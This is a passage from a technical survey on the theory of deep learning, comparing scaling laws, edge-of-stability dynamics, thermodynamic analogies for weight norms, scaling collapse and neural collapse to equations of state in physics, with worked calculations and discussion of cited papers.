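Another derivation starts from the covariance of the data, which describes how its components vary together. The covariance's spectrum lists the variance along each independent direction, from largest to smallest. In photographs, the leading directions are broad patterns of light and dark, and the later ones are fine detail. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026) notes that these variances fall as a power law in natural images and in the internal representations of language models.

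Suppose that learning the *k*-th direction removes an amount *k*^(−1.5) from the loss, and that a model learns the strongest *n* directions and misses the rest. The remaining loss is

(*n* + 1)^(−1.5) + (*n* + 2)^(−1.5) + … ≈ 2/√*n*

The loss is 0.20 with 100 directions learned and 0.02 with 10,000. The power law in the loss comes from the power law in the spectrum. If each direction's contribution halved with every hundred further directions, going from 100 to 1,000 would divide the loss by 512, and the curve would fall more and more steeply on logarithmic axes. A real spectrum has a last direction, after which nothing is left to learn, so we can measure the spectrum to predict where the power law should end.

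Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022) give *n* a definite meaning in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*. They generate data with a power-law spectrum, pass them through a fixed set of random functions, and train only the final layer. The power-law part of the resulting spectrum extends as far as the number of functions or the number of training examples, whichever is smaller, and this limits how many directions the model can learn.

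Physicists use the renormalisation group to find out which details of a system matter at large scales. Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025) apply it to this picture in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*. They remove the weakest directions from the problem, rescale the others, and compare the result with the original. For an infinitely wide network and a power-law spectrum, the reduced problem has the same form as the original, with a different amount of data. They then add a small disturbance, which can represent finite width or a change in the loss function. In the class of networks they study, the effect of this disturbance fades as the data grow, so networks that differ in such details approach the same law. This would explain why the exponent is often insensitive to design. But the calculation assumes a power-law spectrum and covers only networks close to the infinitely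 wide case, whose internal features hardly change in training.

### Features that overlap

A language model has to represent tens of thousands of tokens, and many more concepts, in internal vectors with at most a few thousand components. It can do so by giving these features directions that are not quite perpendicular, which is called superposition. The features then interfere with each other, because activating one slightly activates others.

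*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) studies this trade-off in a toy model that compresses a list of features into *m* dimensions and tries to recover it. With weak superposition, the model represents about the *m* most frequent features and drops the rest. Its loss is proportional to the summed frequencies of the dropped features, the same kind of sum as in the spectral account. If the *i*-th feature occurs with frequency proportional to *i*^(−1.2), the loss should fall as *m*^(−0.2).

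With strong superposition, the model represents every feature, and the loss comes from overlaps between the features' directions. Two random directions in *m* dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/*m*, so the loss falls as 1/*m*, almost regardless of how often each feature occurs. In the experiments, three very different frequency distributions all gave near power laws under strong superposition, while only the power-law distribution did under weak superposition. The exponent under strong superposition depended on the frequencies only when they fell off very steeply.

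Liu and colleagues report that four families of open language models show strong superposition and that their losses fit the 1/*m* rule. If developers increase depth in proportion to width, the number of parameters grows as the cube of the width, so 1/*m* becomes *N*^(−1/3), and the exponent is close to the fitted 0.34. But the toy model has no transformer layers, and many other mechanisms could give an exponent near a third. Kaplan's finding that width matters little at a fixed number of parameters also seems hard to reconcile with an explanation based on width. The two are compatible only if widening a model lowers the loss about as much as the accompanying reduction in depth raises it.

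### An exponent computed from text

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) offers the most demanding test so far. It uses two statistics of the training text to compute the exponent for data, without fitting any constants.

One statistic is the rate at which context reduces uncertainty. Let *H*ₙ be the average uncertainty about the next token, in nats, for an ideal predictor that knows the previous *n* tokens. They assume that *H*ₙ approaches its limit as *n*^(−γ). The other is the rate at which the correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance *n* between them, which they take to be *n*^(−β). (This β describes the text and is unrelated to the β in Hoffmann's formula.)

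The derivation compares signal with noise. Anyone who estimates a correlation from *P* tokens makes a random error of about 1/√*P*, so a correlation of strength *n*^(−β) stands out only if *n* is smaller than about *P*^(1/(2β)). They call this distance the prediction horizon, and assume that a network trained on *P* tokens cannot make use of anything farther back. If the network quickly learns to use everything nearer, its loss is close to the ideal uncertainty at the horizon. Putting *n* = *P*^(1/(2β)) into *n*^(−γ) gives

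*L* − *H*∞ ∝ *P*^(−γ/(2β))

They tested the formula on TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written stories, and on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| γ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| β | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted exponent | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Fitted exponent, first 5 points of the loss curve | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
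| Fitted exponent, longest fit | 0.149 to 0.175 (12 points) | 0.147 to 0.161 (8 points) |

On TinyStories, ten times as much text should extend the horizon 3.7-fold and lower the loss by about 35 percent. The theory also applies to the loss at each context length separately. The loss curves for different context lengths differ widely, but they nearly coincided when Cagnetta and colleagues multiplied each loss by *n*^γ and divided the amount of data by *n*^(2β). This is stronger support for the theory than the match in slope, because the same two exponents have to align all the curves.

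The agreement is imperfect. On TinyStories, the fitted exponent falls as the fit includes larger datasets. For a network modeled on Meta's LLaMA, the curves aligned best with β near 0.65, well outside the measured range. The formula would then give an exponent of 0.25, yet the network's overall loss was still consistent with 0.185.

The statistics for WikiText are also limited. Its γ comes from three points and its β from six, and its correlations follow one power law up to about 32 tokens and another beyond. The team could not measure γ by counting, because almost every long context occurs only once, so they estimated it from the losses of trained networks. Several architectures, including one that is not a transformer, gave consistent values, which suggests that γ is a property of the text.

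The largest gap is in scale, since the horizons in these experiments reach a few tens of tokens, while commercial models train on trillions of tokens and accept contexts of more than 100,000. The main fits are also straight lines through the loss itself, with no floor subtracted, so the results are not comparable with the data exponents of 0.28 and 0.37 fitted to Hoffmann's runs, which describe the loss above a floor. The formula covers only the amount of data, so the exponent for model size still needs its own derivation.

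### One curve, several mechanisms

Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) already counted at least three distinct explanations of the data-dependent exponents in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*. We can't use the loss curve to choose between them, because they were all built to produce a power law. The curve also doesn't show that the data contain a power law. Strong superposition produces a power-law loss without one in the data, and Cagnetta and colleagues describe work by Barkeshli and others that found power-law losses on random walks over graphs with no explicit power law in their structure.

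The gas laws once had the same problem. Newton showed in 1687 that a gas of stationary particles would obey Boyle's law if neighbouring particles repelled each other with a force inversely proportional to their distance. The moving particles of the kinetic theory obey the same law, so evidence for that theory had to come from other predictions. For example, Maxwell deduced that the viscosity of a gas does not depend on its density, a surprising result that experiments confirmed in the 1860s.

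Accounts of scaling also differ in how they predict the exponent will respond to changes in the data. Retraining on text with altered word frequencies should change the exponent if superposition is weak but not if it is strong. On the manifold account, changing the dimension of the data should change the exponent. Some of the accounts may be compatible. For example, a manifold could explain the term for model size in Hoffmann's formula while the prediction horizon explains the term for data.

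*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) derives two of the mechanisms from one model. Brill represents possible inputs as points on a lattice and links neighbouring points at random when the same function would serve for both. Percolation theory, the mathematics of such random clusters, shows that the structure depends on the fraction of possible links that are present. Up to a critical fraction, the points form many separate clusters, and learning resembles acquiring many discrete skills in order of usefulness. Above it, one giant cluster dominates and the manifold account applies. At the threshold itself, cluster sizes follow a power law and the theory gives a data exponent of 0.5, well above the values fitted to Hoffmann's runs. Brill suggests that language models could still learn more efficiently from data, but the mismatch could equally mean that text does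 not have this structure. He tested the model only with nearest-neighbour regression on simulated clusters, where it did well.

### Does the exponent belong to the data?

Sharma and Kaplan's theory suggests that a developer who wants a steeper curve should work on the data rather than the network. In their theory, architecture affects the exponent only by changing the dimension of the manifold. They cite Kaplan's finding that transformers and LSTMs, an older design, have similar exponents over a wide range of sizes.

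Bi and Calhoun (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Redundancy Laws*, state the position more strongly. For kernel regression, which fits combinations of fixed features, they derive an exponent from the smoothness of the target and the steepness of the data's spectrum. They conclude that the exponent depends on the data and their representation rather than on the architecture. The paper mistakenly assumes a spectrum that becomes flatter as the steepness parameter rises, but the formula is standard and holds if the assumption is corrected. A more serious problem is that a trained network learns its own representation. Bi and Calhoun accept that training would raise the exponent if it steepened the spectrum, and architecture and optimiser can both affect whether it does.

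There is also direct evidence that training affects the exponent. In the superposition experiments, Liu and colleagues changed it by adjusting weight decay, an optimiser setting that shrinks the parameters, without changing the data. Training noise can also change the exponent in the spectral account. In the analysis by Peraza Coppola and colleagues, a fixed amount of noise hides every direction whose variance is below a threshold proportional to 1/*P*. With the *k*^(−1.5) spectrum used earlier, *P* examples then reveal only about *P*^(2/3) directions instead of *P*, and the exponent for data drops from 1/2 to 1/3.

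Cagnetta and colleagues take a position in between. Their formula holds only for networks that learn quickly within the horizon, and they expect shallow networks and kernel methods to do worse. Among networks that learn quickly, architecture would affect the height of the curve but not its slope, which would fit the similar exponents of LSTMs and transformers. That slope need not be the best possible. They cite experiments on artificial hierarchical languages in which convolutional networks, which apply the same operation at every position, learned more efficiently from data than transformers. Simon and colleagues see this theory as progress but still judge that no framework can reliably predict exponents from the properties of a dataset and an architecture in realistic settings.

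## Has a true equation of state been found for training?

Researchers must refit the constants in the loss law for each dataset and cannot yet derive them from theory. They have had more success with relations that describe the training process itself. One gives the overall size of the weights (another word for the parameters) and has the form *pV* = *RT*. Another gives the curvature of the loss, and a third concerns the shape of the whole loss curve.

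### An ideal gas of weights

Most modern networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale signals to a standard size. Doubling all the weights just before such a layer therefore leaves the output unchanged. Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2025), in *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics*, studied networks in which this holds for every trained weight. Only the direction of the vector of all *d* weights affects what such a network computes, but the vector's length *r* still affects training.

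Two processes change *r*. Weight decay multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ the strength of the decay. The gradient step, on the other hand, lengthens the vector. Because the loss does not depend on *r*, the gradient is at right angles to the weights, and a sideways step from a point on a circle ends outside the circle. The gradient also weakens as the vector grows: if its length is *g* at *r* = 1, it is *g*/*r* in general. By Pythagoras's theorem, one step gives

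new *r*² = (1 − ηλ)²*r*² + η²*g*²/*r*²

The two effects balance when 2ηλ*r*² = η²*g*²/*r*², if we ignore a tiny term in (ηλ)². Most of *g*² is noise, which arises because each step uses a small random batch of the data. If the noise has variance σ² in each of the *d* − 1 directions at right angles to the weights, then *g*² = σ²(*d* − 1), and the length settles where

*r*⁴ = ησ²(*d* − 1)/(2λ)

Now call λ the pressure *p*, *r*²/2 the volume *V*, and ησ²/(2*r*²) the temperature *T*. Multiplying both sides by λ/(2*r*²) gives

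*pV* = *RT*, with *R* = (*d* − 1)/2

Stronger weight decay compresses the network, and noisier gradients expand it. Doubling the weight decay λ while halving the learning rate η leaves the temperature unchanged and halves the volume, as in Boyle's law.

Calling *T* a temperature is partly justified. If the noise is equally strong in all directions, the network's weights keep changing, and the time they spend near any direction is proportional to e^(−*L*/*T*), where *L* is the loss there. Molecules in a gas follow the same rule, with energy in place of loss.

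The equation, however, adds nothing to the formula for *r*. The gas law could have turned out false, because an experimenter can measure the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas with separate instruments. Here the definition of temperature already contains *r*. Sadrtdinov's team also chose the definitions of pressure and volume so that a thermodynamic quantity, the Gibbs free energy, would be lowest at the equilibrium length. They acknowledge that the formula for *r* follows from their equation for noisy training without any thermodynamics, and they treat their test of it mainly as a sanity check.

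For stronger evidence they turned to a Maxwell relation, one of the identities that connect entropy to quantities that are easier to measure. Entropy *S* here measures how widely the network wanders. In their set-up the relation becomes

∂*S*/∂ln η − ∂*S*/∂ln λ = (*d* − 1)/2

They trained a narrow version of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset. The network had 43,692 weights, and each run lasted a million steps. They estimated the entropy of each run from the distances between 1,000 saved weight vectors, then fitted a smooth surface to the results. The two sides of the relation differed by at most about 3 percent. This was the smallest maximum error among the four combinations of network and dataset trained at a fixed learning rate. The largest errors for the other three were 5.6, 17.6 and 23.3 percent, though the last two occurred near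 the edges of the range of settings.

Even the 3 percent is weaker support for thermodynamics than it seems. The entropy is the sum of the spread of the directions and (*d* − 1) ln *r*. By the formula for *r*, raising ln η by 1 adds (*d* − 1)/4 to the second term and raising ln λ by 1 subtracts the same amount, apart from any change in σ². These two effects differ by (*d* − 1)/2, exactly as the Maxwell relation requires. The contributions from the spread of the directions and from σ² cancel out if both quantities depend only on the product ηλ. The relation would then hold whether or not the directions followed the thermal rule. The experiment therefore retests the formula for *r*, and also tests the dependence on ηλ alone, which earlier theory had already predicted.

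### From ideal gas to real gas

Real networks depart from the ideal in several ways. The noise level σ² changes with the settings, so researchers have to measure it during the run to calculate *T*. At λ = 0.1, the temperature even falls as the learning rate rises from 0.1 to about 0.3, then rises again. The noise also differs between directions. Some other function then replaces the training loss as the energy, and nobody has an explicit formula for it in networks like these. As a result, Sadrtdinov and colleagues could test their predictions about free energy only in a simulation with three parameters.

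Some networks never reach equilibrium. When the team made the ResNet wide enough to fit every training image, the noise at low learning rates faded during training and the network kept moving toward a minimum. The team also tested a more practical ResNet, in which 1,600 of the 176,152 parameters lacked the scaling property. Its weights settled at a greater length than the formula gives, but the Maxwell relation held to within 8.6 percent.

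The team suggests treating such networks as real gases. Engineers often write the real-gas law as *V* = *Z RT*/*p*, where the compressibility factor *Z* is 1 for an ideal gas and varies with pressure and temperature for a real one. It is about 0.66 for the strongly compressed carbon dioxide in the earlier example. In a network, the varying total noise would replace *Z*. But van der Waals's equation gives *Z* from two constants, whereas the team offers no formula for the noise, so *Z* only gives a name to the discrepancy.

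The continuous equation behind the theory leaves out the part of *g*² that comes from the gradient on the full dataset. Restoring it brings the predicted lengths closer to the measured ones at high learning rates.

### The edge of stability

During training, a network's sharpness tends to rise and then hover near 2/η, where η is the learning rate. This relation involves only that one setting and no fitted constant. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues documented it in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021), using networks trained on the full dataset at every step. Simon and colleagues list it with the scaling laws as a counterpart to the laws of Boyle and Hooke.

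The simplest loss with this threshold is *L* = ½*hx*², where *h* is the curvature. Each step multiplies *x* by 1 − η*h*, where η is the learning rate. If η is 0.01 and *h* is 190, the factor is −0.9, and after 20 steps *x* shrinks to 12 percent of its starting size. If *h* is 210, the factor is −1.1, and after 20 steps *x* grows to 6.7 times its starting size.

On this loss, training with *h* = 210 would diverge. Networks usually avoid divergence because their curvature can change. *Self-Stabilization* (Damian, Nichani and Lee, 2022) explains how. Suppose that *h* depends on a second parameter *y*, so that *L* = ½*h*(*y*)*x*². The gradient with respect to *y* is ½*h*′(*y*)*x*², and since *x*² is positive on both sides of the valley, every step moves *y* toward lower curvature. This push grows with the square of the oscillation in *x*, until *h* falls below 2/η and the oscillation dies down.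 Ordinary training then tends to raise the curvature again, for reasons that are less well understood.

*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2025) turns this mechanism into an equation for the average path through the oscillations. When one direction is at the edge, the equation is

d*w*/d*t* = −η(∇*L* + ½*v*∇*S*)

Here *w* is the weights, *S* is now the sharpness, and *v* is the average squared size of the oscillation. Requiring *S* to stay at 2/η determines *v*, so there is nothing to fit. In experiments on several kinds of network, the calculated path followed the real one closely over long stretches of training. Like the kinetic theory of gases, this explanation also predicts something new, the size of the oscillations.

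The rule extends to other optimisers, with thresholds that researchers can calculate beforehand. For Adam, a widely used optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter, the threshold is 38/η at a common momentum setting, if curvature is measured relative to those step sizes. However, the sharpness may never reach the threshold if the learning rate is very low or the run is very short, and with cross-entropy loss it often falls again late in training.

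With the small batches that developers ordinarily use, the sharpness usually settles below 2/η or doesn't settle at a predictable value. *Edge of Stochastic Stability* (Andreyev and Beneventano, 2024) reports that the curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's gradient, averaged over batches, does settle near 2/η. If the result holds widely, the original law used the wrong variable for ordinary training. For now, the best-tested version of the edge of stability applies to training without batch noise, while the ideal-gas relation applies when noise keeps the weights moving.

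### One curve for every size

Scaling collapse comes closer to the loss law, because it concerns how the loss falls during a run. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, trained transformers with about 10 to 80 million parameters to predict chess moves or the pixels of small images. They gave each model the compute-optimal number of tokens for its size, up to a constant factor, and rescaled its loss curve as

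ℓ(*x*) = [*L*(*x*) − *L*₀]/[*L*(1) − *L*₀]

where *x* is the fraction of training completed and *L*₀ is the fitted floor, called *E* in Hoffmann's formula. The curves for models of different sizes then fell almost exactly on top of one another.

The loss law explains why, at least when the learning rate is constant. When compute is split optimally between model size and data, the excess loss from limited data at the end of training is a fixed multiple of the excess from limited model size. With the exponents from the Besiroglu refit, that multiple is 0.95. A tenth of the way through training, the excess from limited data is 2.3 times its final value, so the total excess is about 1.64 times its final value for every model size. If training length grows too fast or too slowly with model size, the multiple varies with model size and the curves no longer coincide.

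Qiu's team compared the spread between the rescaled curves for different model sizes with the variation between runs that differ only in their random seed. At a constant learning rate, the two were similar. When the learning rate fell to zero by the end of training, the spread between sizes was smaller than the seed variation for as much as the last half of training. They call this "supercollapse".

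The curves can agree more closely than the noise would suggest because each is divided by its own final excess. A run with an unlucky seed tends to stay above average, and the division removes most of that deviation. The remaining noise accumulates between a given point and the end of the run, and it is small when the learning rate is low. The formula also makes every curve equal 1 at *x* = 1, so agreement far from the end is better evidence of a common law.

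The collapse is sensitive to mistakes in scaling. In the chess experiment, the best number of training tokens grew as model size to the power 1.02. Raising the exponent to 1.2 gave a model eight times larger 12 times as many tokens, instead of 8.3 times as many. Final losses were only slightly worse, but the curves clearly separated. In simpler networks, the team stopped adjusting the learning rate for width, and the collapse failed even among small models with nearly identical final losses. A developer could use such a failure to find a badly scaled setting before paying for a large run.

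This use could be circular. If every failure to collapse is taken as proof of bad scaling, no result can count against the law. Qiu's team avoided this by estimating the best training length separately, from the lowest loss reached at each level of compute.

These models were small and were not trained on ordinary text. *Scaling with Collapse* (Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to families of language models in which width, depth, batch size and other settings change together. The curves collapsed onto a common curve when the settings suited the amount of data, and departures from it were an early sign of training problems.

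Chickering, Lin and colleagues (2026) at Luma AI found a similar pattern in image generators. In *ABRA*, they trained diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into pictures, at sizes from 60 million to 2 billion parameters. They could compare the collapse with seed variation only for the three smallest models, which had up to 250 million parameters. After the first 15 percent of training, the smoothed spread between these models never exceeded the seed variation.

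They conclude that the family is at or near compute-optimal at 200 image tokens per parameter. The collapse does not establish that ratio, because in the derivation the curves also coincide at any fixed multiple of the best training length. Collapse can therefore show that data should grow in proportion to model size, but not how much data each parameter needs. The test may also be insensitive when the loss is so noisy. The 60-million-parameter model is one of the three that collapsed, even though Chickering and colleagues excluded it from their scaling-law fit as a clear outlier.

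### Heat and the learning rate

The shape of the common curve depends on the learning-rate schedule, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose a direction has curvature *h* and noise variance *s*², and let *x* be the distance from the minimum along it. With learning rate η, each step reduces the average *x*² by about 2η*hx*² and adds η²*s*², so the two balance when *x*² = η*s*²/(2*h*). The extra loss, ½*hx*², is then η*s*²/4. This does not depend on the curvature, so steep and shallow directions with equal noise contribute equally, much like equipartition in the physics of heat. Halving the learning rate halves this extra loss if the noise stays the same, which helps to explain why the loss drops quickly when developers lower the rate near the end of a run.

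Qiu's team used a formula of this kind to calculate the loss under one schedule from a run under another. A single fitted coefficient of 0.21, close to the theoretical 0.25, worked across several schedules, model sizes and training lengths. The method requires the gradient noise under the new schedule, so it can't forecast the loss from the schedule alone. But the ratio of noise to excess loss was nearly the same at every model size, so a developer could perhaps measure it on a small model and apply it to a large one.

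Ziming Liu, Yizhou Liu and colleagues draw a wider analogy with thermodynamics in *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training* (2025). They assume that the loss surface resembles a river valley, with steep sides and a floor that slopes gently downward. Noise makes the network bounce between the sides, which corresponds to heat, while slower movement along the floor produces the lasting improvement. They derive counterparts to temperature, entropy and the laws of thermodynamics, and use them to suggest learning-rate schedules. A high learning rate speeds progress along the floor but keeps the network higher up the sides, so a good schedule keeps the rate high for a long time and then lowers it. How far this advice applies depends on how well the valley describes a real loss surface.

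### How close do they come?

The formula for weight length and the edge of stability resemble an equation of state by the test of sufficiency, because each describes a condition that training reaches from many starting points. But if σ² is constant, *r*⁴ takes about 1/(4ηλ) steps to approach its equilibrium value, which is 250,000 steps when η and λ are both 0.001. A run that ends sooner, or keeps changing its learning rate, may never be near equilibrium. Scaling collapse is closer to a law of motion, because it describes the path of training rather than an equilibrium.

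Collapse differs from corresponding states mainly in being less general. Argon and methane follow nearly the same curve after rescaling, whereas a new dataset, architecture or schedule gives networks a new curve. Qiu and colleagues compare their result to simple models of magnets, in which lattices of different sizes share a curve but a different lattice structure changes it. A fluid's critical values are also known before an experiment begins, but the final loss used to rescale a training curve is known only when the run ends, unless researchers forecast it with a scaling law.

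The edge of stability is the best of these relations for prediction, since the learning rate alone gives the expected sharpness. The weight-length formula needs a measurement of noise from the run, and collapse needs an estimate of *L*₀. Experiments support all three, since changing the settings changed the results. Their limits are partly known, but developers can't yet use a measure of batch noise to predict how far the sharpness will fall below 2/η. The edge of stability is therefore the closest to an equation of state for training, though its most accurate form applies to a procedure that developers seldom use.

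None of these relations describes what a network has learned to do. The derivation of *pV* = *RT* does not use the labels on the training images, so a classifier trained on randomly shuffled labels could obey it too. The volume in that equation does not affect the network's output. Scaling collapse removes the final loss from every curve, and two models on the same curve can differ in how well they play chess.

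## Do trained networks share a common internal geometry?

An image classifier turns each picture into a list of numbers, its last-layer features, and a final linear layer turns those features into a score for each class. Because the network's answers depend directly on these features, they are a better guide to what it has learned than its sharpness or the length of its weights. In the best-studied case, the features of separately trained networks approach the same simple geometric figure, even though the networks have different weights.

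Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, described this figure and called its formation neural collapse. They defined it in terms of class means. A class mean is the average feature vector of the training images in one class, measured from the average over all classes. Neural collapse has four parts:

1. The features of all training images in a class gather at the class mean.
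2. The class means have equal lengths and equal angles between them, and lie as far apart as these conditions allow. They form a regular simplex, which is a triangle for three classes and a tetrahedron for four.
3. The final layer's weight vector for each class points in the same direction as the class mean.
4. The network in effect chooses the class whose mean is nearest.

The angle follows from the symmetry. Let each of the *C* class means have length 1. They sum to zero, because we measure them from their own average, so the squared length of their sum is also zero. That squared length equals *C* + *C*(*C* − 1) cos θ, and therefore

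cos θ = −1/(*C* − 1)

For ten classes, the cosine is −1/9 and the angle is 96.4 degrees. For a thousand classes, the angle is 90.06 degrees, so the class means are almost perpendicular.

Papyan and colleagues trained 480 networks from three families of design (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven standard image collections, from handwritten digits to the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. For each of the 21 combinations of design and collection, they analysed the network with the lowest final test error. Collapse continued throughout what they call the terminal phase of training, which begins when the network classifies practically every training image correctly. Further training can still lower the loss by raising the probability the network assigns to the right answers. During this phase, accuracy on new images rose in 18 of the 21 combinations. The median change was a gain of 0.35 percentage points,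 but on ImageNet accuracy fell for two of the three designs, by 2.7 points in one case.

Papyan and colleagues prove that if the first two of the four properties hold exactly, the best final layer for those features also has the other two. An explanation therefore has to account only for why the features gather and why the angles are equal.

### Why features collapse

The usual explanation ignores most of the network and assumes that training can place each image's last-layer features anywhere. Training then minimises the cross-entropy loss plus a penalty, representing weight decay, on the squared lengths of the features and of the final layer's weights.

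If two images of the same class have the features (3, 1) and (3, −1), each has a squared length of 10, while their average, (3, 0), has a squared length of 9. For a fixed final layer, cross-entropy is a convex function of the features, so replacing both feature vectors with their average cannot raise the images' mean loss, and it lowers the penalty on squared length. At the minimum, all images of a class must therefore have the same features.

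The equal angles arise because the loss falls when the right class scores high and the others score low. Without the penalty, the network could keep improving these scores by making its features longer. The penalty limits their length, so lowering the loss further requires directions that separate the classes well. If every class has the same number of images, there is no reason to separate one pair of classes more than another. Simon and colleagues credit Zhu and colleagues (2021) with explaining the simplex as the minimum for cross-entropy with a small amount of weight decay.

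This argument doesn't use the images, so it is general, but it also doesn't show whether a real network can place its features so freely. *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse* (2024) gives the first proof for networks trained end to end. It shows that the features of each class gather together in networks that have a wide first layer, end in at least two linear layers, and are trained by gradient descent with weight decay. Proving the regular angles also requires the solution to be either nearly optimal or stable at a large learning rate.

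Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli extended the theory to more modern designs in *Neural Collapse Is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (2025). But training may not find the best possible solution. *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (2026) argues that the choice of optimiser affects whether collapse appears, and the free-variable model does not include the optimiser.

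### New images do not collapse

These results all concern the images used in training. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, measured the ratio of the spread within classes to the spread between class means, for both training images and new ones, using several network designs on five image collections. The ratio usually fell close to zero on the training images, but it stayed much higher on new images in every case.

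Complete collapse of new images onto the correct class means is an unrealistic standard. Hui and colleagues point out that if a network trained on ten pictures sent every new picture to the correct class mean, ten pictures would be enough to build an ideal classifier. They therefore also tested a weaker definition, in which new images may land on any class mean, right or wrong. New images did not collapse in this sense either.

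When the team increased the training set from 12,500 to 50,000 pictures, the spread on new images fell but the spread on training images rose. The networks that collapsed most completely in training therefore generalised worst. *Neural Collapse* (2022), a review, likewise describes networks that all collapsed on their training images but whose test performance depended on the optimiser. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* goes further and argues that measured features in artificial networks and in the visual cortex do not support the collapse hypothesis.

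Collapse can also discard useful information. Hui and colleagues trained a network to separate four kinds of vehicle from four kinds of animal, then retrained it to distinguish all eight. Retraining from more collapsed versions of the network gave lower final accuracy, but those versions had also trained longer in the first stage, so the experiment does not show that collapse was the cause. Still, if a network mapped every picture to one of two points, no final layer could classify more than a quarter of the pictures correctly.

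### Tokens as classes

A language model is also a classifier, with one class for each token in its vocabulary, but it violates the usual conditions for collapse. In *Linguistic Collapse*, Wu and Papyan (2024) trained 230 small models, with 3.4 million to 205 million parameters, on TinyStories. The vocabulary had 29,233 tokens, but a simplex in *d* dimensions has at most *d* + 1 corners, and the widest model had only 1,024 dimensions. Some tokens were also far more common than others, and the same context was often followed by different tokens. More than half of the sequences begin "Once upon a time", for example, and about a quarter of those do not continue with a comma. A model gives identical contexts identical features, so those features cannot lie at two different class means.

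Partial collapse still developed with scale. Larger models and models trained for longer had less spread within each class relative to the distances between classes. Their class means covered a sphere more evenly, and their predictions agreed more often with the nearest-mean rule. But the overlaps between class means became less uniform, and the final layer's weight vectors did not line up with the class means. So the second part of neural collapse held only in a looser form, and the third part did not hold.

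To separate collapse from model size, Wu and Papyan compared 21 copies of one small model that differed only in the order of their training data. Agreement with the nearest-mean rule and the evenness of the class means each accounted for 49 percent of the variation in validation loss, while the spread within classes accounted for only 19 percent. Five of the seven properties they tested were statistically significant individually. Only three remain so after a standard correction for testing seven at once, and the spread within classes is not one of them.

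Neural collapse does unusually well on the known-limits test, one of the five tests for a phenomenological law, because a researcher can check before training whether the classes are few, balanced and unambiguous.

### From layer to layer

Weaker forms of collapse also occur before the last layer. *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) tracks which units in a layer tend to be active together for each class. As the features gather at their class means, these patterns differ more between classes and vary more within each class.

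Hangfeng He and Weijie Su proposed a more exact regularity in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning* (2023). Let *D*₀ be the ratio of the spread within classes to the spread between them at the start of a trained classifier. After *l* layers the ratio is about

*D*ₗ = *D*₀ρ^*l*

where ρ is a constant below 1, so every layer reduces the ratio by the same factor. Suppose that the ratio falls from 100 to 1 over 20 layers. Then ρ is 0.794, each layer removes about 21 percent of the remaining ratio, and after ten layers the ratio should be 10. If each layer instead removed an equal amount, it would still be about 50. Two measurements thus fix the expected value at every layer between them. This is surprising, because ordinary training scores only the final output and does not require the layers to share the work equally.

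Simon and colleagues call the improvement "often" regular, which suggests exceptions. They also report that a phenomenological model by Shi and colleagues (2025) reproduces the qualitative features of the improvement. He and Su later found a similar law in language models, where each layer reduces a measure of next-token prediction error by about the same factor. If that error fell from 0.9 to 0.3 over 24 layers, each layer would remove about 4.5 percent of the remaining error, leaving about 0.52 after 12 layers. Like the loss, this error is an average, so it does not show which tokens the model will get wrong.

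The neural feature ansatz concerns the other end of the network. Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2024) found that, after training, the first layer's weights *W*₁ approximately satisfy

*W*₁ᵀ*W*₁ ∝ average of (∇*f*)(∇*f*)ᵀ

The left side measures how strongly the first layer responds to each direction in the input. The right side measures how strongly the network's output *f* changes along that direction, averaged over the data. If the output were 3*x*₁ + *x*₂, the gradient ∇*f* would be (3, 1, 0, 0, …) everywhere, and the first layer should respond only to that combination.

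Part of the agreement is automatic. The input affects the output only through the first layer, so the output cannot be sensitive to a direction that this layer ignores. The ansatz adds a claim about the relative strengths of the other directions. Simon and colleagues call it heuristic and inexact, but say it often predicts the leading directions very accurately.

### Do different models represent the world alike?

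Huh and colleagues proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that models converge on a shared representation as they become more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text. To test this, they gave photographs to vision models and the matching captions to language models, then compared which items each model placed close together. The better the language model, the more closely its representation resembled those of the vision models.

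In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that part of this trend is an artefact. Some similarity measures that compare all the items at once, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), give a positive score even to unrelated representations, and this score grows with the width of the models. Researchers also tend to report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs. To find the level expected by chance, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of images and captions and repeated the whole analysis.

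They applied this correction to 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model, using 1,024 images and their texts. The correlation between CKA and the language model's performance fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation stayed near 0.85 for a measure that counts how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours two models share. Two models would share about 1 percent of these neighbours (10/1,023) by chance, whatever their width. But the models did not agree on the distances to those neighbours. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on local neighbourhoods rather than on a common overall geometry.

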